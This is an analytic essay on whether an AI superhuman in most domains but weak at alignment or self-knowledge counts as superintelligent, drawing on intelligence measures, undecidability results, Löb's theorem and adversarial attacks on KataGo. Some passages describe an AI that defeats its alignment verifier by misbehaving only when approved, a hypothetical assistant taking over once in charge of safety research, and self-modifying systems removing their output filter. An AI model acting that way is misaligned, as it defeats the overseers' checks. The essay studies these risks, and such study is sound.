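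Alignment skill would matter in every environment where the agent has to build or train another system, so a weakness in it could lower the overall score by up to the combined weight of those environments. Even that combined weight may be tiny, because their descriptions have to include the other system and would presumably be long. The weights depend only on how complex an environment is, not on how difficult it is or how much it matters to humans. Legg and Hutter point out that a very complex environment can be easy, since it might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

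An agent's weakness at knowing its own goals might not affect its score. In this framework the agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. An environment could reward the agent for correctly predicting its own later actions, but the agent could do well just by sticking to whatever it had predicted.

### Whose weights?

Program length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Different reference machines give different weights. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as the prototype of a larger family in which the weights can be any non-negative numbers. As long as rewards stay between 0 and 1, one failure still lowers the overall score by at most the weight of the environment where it happens, so a large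 drop requires a large weight.

A single failure can remove almost all of an agent's overall score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight in the score, while every other environment keeps some positive weight. An agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. They also prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, comes as close as you like to the top score under some choice of weights.

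These constructions are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call some of the machines they use unnatural. Legg and Hutter expect switching from one simple reference machine to another to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. This is plausible for an agent that does well almost everywhere. But ruling out the strange machines requires a principled test for which ones are natural, and Leike and Hutter report that the best-known attempt to find one failed.

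The formula isn't a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that isn't suited to evaluating real agents directly. The formula is useful here because it makes the overall view precise. If intelligence is a weighted sum of limited rewards, no single failure can disqualify an agent unless someone has given that failure a very large weight.

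### A 95% rule that also demands 100%

A usable test needs a list of tasks and a pass mark. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale that runs from fixed automation at AAI-0 through full AGI at AAI-4 to superintelligence at AAI-5. Chojecki rates a system on ten axes, including planning, memory and generality, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean so that systems with uneven ratings score poorly.

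A zero is much easier to get on this scale than in the 20-domain example. Chojecki converts each raw result to a number between 0 and 1, and any result at or below a chosen baseline becomes exactly 0. That baseline might be the performance of a well-tuned language model working alone. One axis covers physical action by robots, so a program without a body would get an overall score of zero if that axis counted. Chojecki avoids this by giving the axis no weight for software agents. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which zeros matter before using the geometric mean.

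The conversion also has an upper limit, such as the performance of an expert team, and anything above it still counts as 1. This cap would reverse the result for the example system, because its superhuman scores could no longer offset its failure. Its nineteen scores of 2 would become 1, and its arithmetic mean would be 0.975, slightly below the human group's.

For AAI-5, Chojecki adds a direct comparison with groups of human experts. In each family of tasks, he divides the system's average lead over the experts by the standard error, which measures how uncertain that lead is. He suggests requiring a lead of two standard errors. The first condition for superintelligence requires such a lead in at least 95% of families and also in every family. Chojecki notices that requiring it in every family makes the 95% figure redundant, but keeps the figure "as a reminder".

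If the example system's leads are statistically clear, it has the required margin in 19 of 20 families (95%), but not in all of them. It therefore meets the condition on a lenient reading but fails it as written. The example doesn't establish whether the system meets the further conditions, such as those on cost and the pace of self-improvement.

A system can lead by two standard errors without being far better, because testing on more tasks makes a small lead easier to detect without making it larger. Suppose a family has 100 tasks and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error is then 0.01, so an average lead of 0.02 equals two standard errors. With 10,000 tasks, an average lead of only 0.002 would.

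Chojecki proves that under certain assumptions a "baby AGI" at level AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 in finite time. One assumption is that the system's margin keeps growing at some minimum rate in every family where it is below the required level. A system that stays stuck in one domain violates this assumption, so the theorem does not imply that the weakness will go away.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

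*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there is no right formula for scoring general intelligence. To give a system a single score, someone has to list the types of task, weight them, measure performance on each and combine the results. One possible formula gives a low score to any system that is seriously incompetent at important tasks, whatever its strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that for any scoring formula, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result, so a score of 3.56 would be precise only because of arbitrary choices made in calculating it.

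Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to count them. In their view, choosing human abilities as the standard is still arbitrary. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

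Some argue that a strange mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who fall for optical illusions. By the same standard, they argue, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that are superhuman in some areas and far below humans in others. Her broader category of "hyperintelligence" includes both savant systems and superintelligences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AIs to keep some weaknesses relative to humans, and consider hyperintelligence much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything.

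The example system doesn't fit Schneider's category of savant systems well. A savant system falls below a normal adult's ability in some areas, as chatbots did when they struggled to count. In the example, the median person scores only 0.02 in the weak domain, so the system is far better than ordinary people in every domain and trails only the best people in the weak one. The term would fit better if the weak domain were knowing one's own goals and most people were better at it than the system.

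Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue convincingly against the idea of one correct score, but they don't show that every comparison is arbitrary, because some comparisons give the same result under all the competing formulas. A system that beats humans at every task scores higher under any weights and any grouping of the tasks. The example system scores higher than humans on either mean unless the weak domain gets at least half the total weight, but it scores lower on the minimum. Their objection still applies to this kind of system because there is no neutral way to choose between a mean and the minimum.

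### Evidence for a common factor

A single scale would be less arbitrary if abilities tended to rise and fall together, as they do among humans. Psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a general factor called g. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who described intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". On this view, test results are evidence of an underlying ability, and the choice of tests matters less because any broad selection should give a similar ranking.

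There is a comparable approach for AI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on a statistical model from Ho and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, D, along with a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is one half. The statistical procedure finds the numbers that best fit all the known results. If one number per model predicts most results well, that is some reason to think it measures something real.

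If a common factor underlies ability across tasks, "superintelligence" could simply mean having an extremely high level of it. An AI that is superhuman at most tasks but fails at one hard problem would then qualify easily. Its failure would be an exception, much as a brilliant mathematician may be unable to recognise faces. A common factor would also be a reason to doubt that such an uneven system would appear.

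Both kinds of evidence have limits. Humans share a brain design, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a test that tracks wider abilities in one species may not do so in anything else. Leading AI models resemble each other in design and training data, and their developers try to improve many skills at once, so scores would tend to rise together even without a single underlying ability. A factor also summarises only the abilities that have been tested. If no benchmark measures how well a model predicts its own future behaviour, a high index is weak evidence that the model can do this well. Even if one does, a single bad result among many will hardly move the index. The fitting procedure treats that result as prediction error, even though it may matter more than any other.

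According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, a score of 0.5 might reflect a bad test rather than a weak system, and no formula for combining scores can correct that.

### Learning the missing skill

Scores like these measure what a system can do when it is tested. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead measuring how quickly a system learns to do what it can't yet do. The paper argues that the field should replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which a system has if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

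They argue that human intelligence was never general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with computers. They think people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They also argue that a system with finite resources that tries to learn everything has little left for each task, and will do worse than one that concentrates on fewer. They therefore reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no real system could be strong in all computable environments. This is a good argument against making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but researchers could still compare systems with imperfect scores.

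Under the proposal, two systems that look identical in the 20-domain example can be classified differently. Suppose both score 0.5 at alignment today, but after a month of practice one scores 1.5 and the other still scores 0.5. The first may well have superhuman adaptable intelligence, since it just hadn't learned alignment yet. The second doesn't have it if alignment counts as important. So the proposal is more lenient than "virtually all" about what a system can do now, but stricter about what it can learn, because it allows no exceptions among important tasks.

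Legg and Hutter raised a version of this issue when they asked whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. Their formula gives some credit for learning speed, because an agent that is slow to work out what an environment rewards will usually collect less of the limited total reward.

Goldfeder and colleagues think speed of adaptation has the advantage of being clearly measurable. But a tester still has to choose which new tasks to set and how much each one counts, so the problem of dividing and weighting domains returns. Practice also requires feedback. A Go program gets a result at the end of every game, while a system that practises alignment may not get feedback on whether its successor has the right goals until much later, if at all. A system could therefore learn very quickly in general and still learn alignment slowly.

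In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence isn't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men argued that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody thinks humans do well in every possible environment, but a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes Hassabis's conclusion that brains are "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

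Hassabis's distinction is fair and supports some optimism about the example system. If the system is at least as general as a human brain, it could eventually learn whatever the best human group knows about alignment. But "given enough time" could mean a month or a million years. For anyone who has to use the system, how long it would take to close the gap matters more than whether it could do so in principle.

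### Whether "virtually all" is too vague to use

One might suspect that "virtually all" has no real content, since nobody has said how many exceptions it allows. Suppose a system beats humans in all 20 domains, then becomes worse than humans in one domain after another. Losing the first domain doesn't seem enough to stop it from counting as a superintelligence, and no later single loss seems decisive either. But after 20 losses the system is worse than humans at everything and clearly isn't a superintelligence.

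"Virtually all" is vague, but it still has clear cases. AlphaGo beats humans in one domain at most, so it fails on any reading of the phrase, while a system that is far ahead in all 20 domains passes on any reading. The difficulty of saying where the phrase stops applying is an old puzzle, usually told about a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. "Tall" and "bald" raise the same puzzle, and people use those words without much trouble. Someone who needs a sharp line can also draw one, as laws do when they make people adults at 18. A threshold of 95% would include a system that is far ahead in 19 of the 20 domains, and a threshold of 96% would exclude it, but AlphaGo would fail either one.

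The way domains are divided causes a more serious problem than the missing threshold. The example system's share of wins was 79%, 95% or 100%, depending on how the testers drew up their list. People may disagree about whether a man is tall, but his height is the same in centimetres and inches. A fixed threshold doesn't help much if the testers can move a system across it by changing only the list.

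Some philosophers deal with vague words by considering every reasonable way of defining them precisely. A word definitely applies to something if it applies under all of these definitions, definitely doesn't if it applies under none, and otherwise the case is borderline. This works for "superintelligence" too, if the reasonable definitions vary in their domains and weights as well as their thresholds. AlphaGo and the system with no weak domain remain clear cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no single correct definition, but the word can still be useful for systems like these.

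The example system is borderline under "virtually all", because reasonable people could choose task lists and thresholds under which it qualifies or ones under which it doesn't. Even if they knew its score on every task, they could still disagree about which tasks belong together and how much the weak one matters, so further tests wouldn't settle the question.

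## Failures that no intelligence could avoid

Humans already do some tasks as well as they can be done. In tic-tac-toe, a careful player can always get at least a draw, so no machine can beat that player within the rules. A machine that won by distracting its opponent or tampering with the board would be doing a different task. Good required an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass every person at all intellectual activities. Read literally, this requirement excludes every possible machine, because tic-tac-toe is an intellectual activity.

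The scores in the 20-domain example have the same problem. If the best humans score 1 at tic-tac-toe, a perfect machine also scores 1 and can't score 2. Even in a field where experts answer 95% of the questions correctly, a machine that gets every question right scores only about 1.05.

One remedy is to measure how much of the possible improvement a system achieves. If H is the human result, S the system's and B the best that anything could achieve, this is

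(S − H) / (B − H).

The machine that answers every question correctly gets (100 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 1, the highest possible value. When humans already reach B, the fraction is undefined because its denominator is zero, and a definition of superintelligence should accept a system that also reaches B. Nobody knows B for most hard tasks, including alignment.

### Tasks with too little information

Nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. The best forecast is a 50% chance of heads, and a superintelligence that gives it has made no mistake.

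Genewein and colleagues describe the theoretical agent AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, because by definition no agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates these weights as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, though programs can approximate it.

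Even AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. Suppose an agent has one chance to pick between two doors, with no clue which one hides a reward. If AIXI picks the right door, a program that always picks the left one will beat it whenever the reward is there. An all-domains definition that counted this as a defeat would exclude the most intelligent agent the theory allows. Testers can avoid the problem by giving both agents the same information and repeating the comparison often enough to cancel out luck.

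### DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence. The table gives some of their examples and adds ways each limit might affect alignment or self-knowledge.

| Limit | Examples | Possible effect on the weak domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Information cannot travel faster than light; erasing it costs energy | Less computation available for predicting oneself or a successor |
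| Real time | Weather, organisms and societies run at their own pace unless a simulation is precise enough | Learning how a successor behaves over several years may take several years |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible | Little direct effect |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge; measurements of finite precision | A new situation may bring out conduct that earlier evidence didn't reveal |
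| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation in the worst case | Nobody can check a large model on every possible input |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems; the halting problem | No general test for alignment; limits on what a system can prove about its own reasoning |

These limits apply to humans too. They can reduce a machine's lead, but don't by themselves explain why it would score 0.5 where humans score 1. For the logical limits, this assumes that a computer could in principle simulate human thought. Genewein and colleagues note that most researchers accept a general version of this assumption, but the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, people might have an ability that programs lack, but nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem for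 every program.

Some failures still count against a system even when no system could solve every case of the problem. Anyone can see that a program that only prints one page will stop, so a system that couldn't see this would have a real weakness. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of cities, but programs routinely find routes that are nearly the shortest. Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity limits are often about the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do much better in practice. They also warn that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

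### Predicting one's own next action

A system may be unable to predict its own behaviour if the prediction affects what it does. Imagine a program that has to press one of two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. Before acting, it runs a routine that predicts which button it will press. It reads the prediction p and then presses the other button, so its action is

a = 1 − p.

Suppose a routine predicts p, which is either 0 or 1, and the actual outcome a is always the opposite, 1 − p. A correct prediction requires p = a, and therefore p = 1 − p, but neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. The routine is wrong whatever it predicts, however sophisticated it is.

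Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use a diagonal argument against an outside verifier, a program meant to decide whether any given AI is aligned. They describe an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces a bad output if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument to prove that no program can solve the halting problem.

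Predicting probabilities doesn't help much. Suppose the program presses button 1 with probability 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that it will. The prediction p = 0.5 is then accurate, but no more informative than a forecast of a coin toss.

People can also defy predictions, as when someone who is told they will order tea orders coffee out of spite. But human overseers have an advantage over the program in the example, because they can keep their forecast secret from it. However intelligent the program is, they could predict its next action correctly every time by running its prediction routine themselves and reversing the answer. To avoid penalising a system for failing to predict itself, testers could ask one copy of it to predict what another copy will do, without showing the second copy the answer.

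The assistant that tries to take over once it is in charge of safety research badly underestimates the chance that it will do so. But it doesn't take over in order to prove its forecast wrong, so the diagonal argument doesn't show that its error was unavoidable.

A program also can't, in general, predict itself by simulating its every step, because it would have to simulate the simulation as well, and so on without end. But predicting a tendency doesn't require simulating every step. People can know that they'll be irritable after a bad night's sleep without knowing what each neuron will do.

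AIXI has a related problem. It considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world it is reasoning about. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this. In its original form, AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score but no full model of itself, so a weakness at self-knowledge is compatible with very high general intelligence, at least on that measure.

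### Why no test works for every program

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to what programs do rather than how their code is written.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a forbidden message. For any program M, someone can write a second program that runs M with its output switched off and then sends a forbidden message. The second program sends the message exactly when M stops. An algorithm that could always detect forbidden messages in advance could therefore also determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

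Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They then show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI, whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge.

But a developer only has to check one AI, and can design it to be easy to check. Melo and colleagues propose building systems from components with proven properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, an ordinary neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output.

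This quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps. An input of only ten characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰ possible values, and an input of 1,000 characters has about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to filter the AI's output. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. The filtered system always gives an output the judge accepts, provided the AI always stops. Filtering takes extra computation and produces some useless answers. An AI agent that keeps calling a model in a loop may never stop, so they would add something like a counter that forces it to finish after a fixed number of steps.

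Guaranteeing that an AI stops makes its alignment decidable, but the AI may still be misaligned. The filter also depends on a good judge, and writing one may be most of the problem. A judge that missed a subtle flaw in a research plan would approve the plan every time.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* draws a much stronger conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's results, arguing that sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible and unpredictable. That may be true of its behaviour in full detail, but an important part of that behaviour can still be predictable. If a program always stops and a filter blocks every forbidden message, it won't send one, however complicated it is inside.

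Rice's theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", so one researcher's verifier can settle more cases than another's. If human researchers' verifiers left 10% of the relevant programs undecided and the example system's left 20%, the system would be worse than the humans at this part of alignment research, even though a perfect verifier is impossible.

### Checking a system that changes itself

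In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that a proof about one program may not apply to the next version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can verify one fixed, finite system, though this may take an impractical amount of computation. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, including whichever one an AI might adopt next.

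The paper then considers a process that rewrites programs and removes a safety property from at least one of them. It proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after the rewrite. On this view, only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification, and therefore only narrow AI can.

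This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite leaves it with an answer only for the input 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe before the rewrite therefore knows that it will be unsafe afterwards. The undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a rewriting process that never destroys the safety property. A developer might require every new version to stop after a fixed number of steps and to pass its output through the same filter. The system's answers could then keep changing while the property still held. But a system that can rewrite any part of itself could remove the filter, so the objection does count against relying on a certificate for an earlier version.

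### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, and so about a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013, using agents that act only when they can prove that an action achieves their goal. *Tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

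Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs. It can't approve each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system T, then for every statement φ the agent has to prove in T that

□φ → φ,

where □φ means "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says that if T can prove this for a given φ, it can already prove φ itself. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. If T could give the guarantee for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

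This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

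An agent can also stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical induction, a 2016 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. An agent that reasons with probabilities can be very confident in a successor's conclusions without proving that they are always true.

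Demski and colleagues try to show when an agent would have no reason to change itself. Their simplest case is an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, picking the plan with the highest expected value. They assume that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

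They find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't realistically work out every response in advance, and an agent that did would have no later decisions to trust. They prove a similar result for an agent that decides one action at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

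The Löbian obstacle therefore remains a serious problem for anyone who wants a chain of machines to prove each other safe, but it doesn't show that a machine can't build an aligned successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. Humans also face the obstacle, since a mathematician can't use a standard proof system to prove that everything the system proves is true. People trust such systems anyway, partly because they understand them and have found no contradictions, and a machine can have the same reasons.

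### There is always a harder task

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that a more capable AI will still fail, because there is always a harder problem to attempt. In replies to comments, its author adds that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and recording the results, so a superintelligence that attempts something radically new will have no existing knowledge to help it. The author thinks this makes it more dangerous, because it could kill people by accident in an experiment with advanced physics.

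Commenters doubted that such mistakes would matter much. One pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but that such errors hardly affect humans' superiority over chimpanzees in a conflict. Another expected mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence. A simulation of a million identical objects can use the same few parameters for all of them, so a superintelligence could fit it to relatively little data and then use it to test plans. This works less well for a new physics experiment, because the simulation might leave out what the experiment was meant to discover.

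Even if the argument about the danger is right, a definition that excluded any system that failed at some harder task would exclude every system. A machine that failed at physics problems no human could attempt would still be far ahead of humans at physics.

The argument does reveal a problem with measuring alignment. The commenter expected mistakes to disappear, except with still smarter superintelligences, because simulating one would amount to building it. A more capable system might want to build more capable successors, which may be harder to align.

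Suppose humans are at level 1 on some scale of ability and can align machines up to level 2, while a system at level 10 can align machines up to level 8. If each has to align a machine slightly more capable than itself, the humans succeed and the system fails. But if both have to align the same machine at level 5, only the system succeeds. The example system's score of 0.5 is evidence of a weakness relative to humans only if it comes from a test in which both have to align the same machine.

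## Experiments on superhuman Go programs with a specific weakness

A program far above human level can still make mistakes that people easily avoid. The clearest case is KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go. It is stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, but researchers have built an opponent that beats it almost every time, even though that opponent loses to beginners.

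### Why people call KataGo superhuman

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo also searches ahead before each move. Users measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

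Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where the gap d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's share of wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

KataGo's estimated rating is about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, while the best human had a rating of 3,845, so KataGo should win about 98% of its games against that player. The estimate is based on another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and on games between programs. It doesn't use games between KataGo and top professionals, so it depends on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is also stronger than C.

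A match in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this head start at about 18 points. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

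Shin did better than many experts had predicted. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) mentions analysts who thought he might need a six-stone handicap. But International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he called beating AI in an even game "currently impossible". So KataGo is still stronger than the best human, though the gap may be smaller than people thought.

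### An opponent that plays badly and wins

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses. The adversary could use KataGo's network to compute its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings and could only make legal moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

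A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until no further move could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against this defended version, and it exploited a different weakness. It places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has time to save the ring but fails to do so. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

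The new adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave it a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

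The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about beginner level. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human. The formula fails here because strength isn't transitive. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. The comparison with beginners is slightly unfair, since the adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

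Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's method by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several leading programs.

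Superhuman chess programs have similar gaps. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions collections of problems that are difficult for these programs but that people can solve by reasoning.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game against the new networks, but after more training it won 47% of its games against a defended network that used 4,096 visits per move.

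Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network at the time, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might evaluate each part of a ring without detecting that the parts form a loop.

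Each defence failed against a newly trained cyclic adversary:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The transformer program was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman with half as much search.

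The defences made attacks harder. Against the program from the nine rounds, one adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits per move and 4% at 4,096. But a defence against one form of the ring often failed against a slightly different one, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. An adversary that exploited this flaw won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

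Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to defend rings, because its opponent hasn't learned to attack them.

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. The project announced its first official release with support for transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. The 2024 result suggests that a transformer alone won't remove the weakness, but the program tested then hadn't practised on ring positions, whereas KataGo has. The ratings on KataGo's website don't settle the question, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which could all have the same blind spot. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against the attack, so it is unclear whether the strongest current version still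 has the weakness.

The match in July 2026 wasn't such a test. Press accounts don't mention a ring; they describe Shin winning with long memorised openings, careful defence of his territory and, in the second game, a successful fight in the centre.

### Average and worst-case performance

KataGo's average performance and its worst-case performance are very different. Let v(σ) be its chance of beating an opponent σ, and p(σ) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Its average performance is

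Σ p(σ) × v(σ),

and its worst-case performance is the lowest value of v(σ) among the opponents under consideration.

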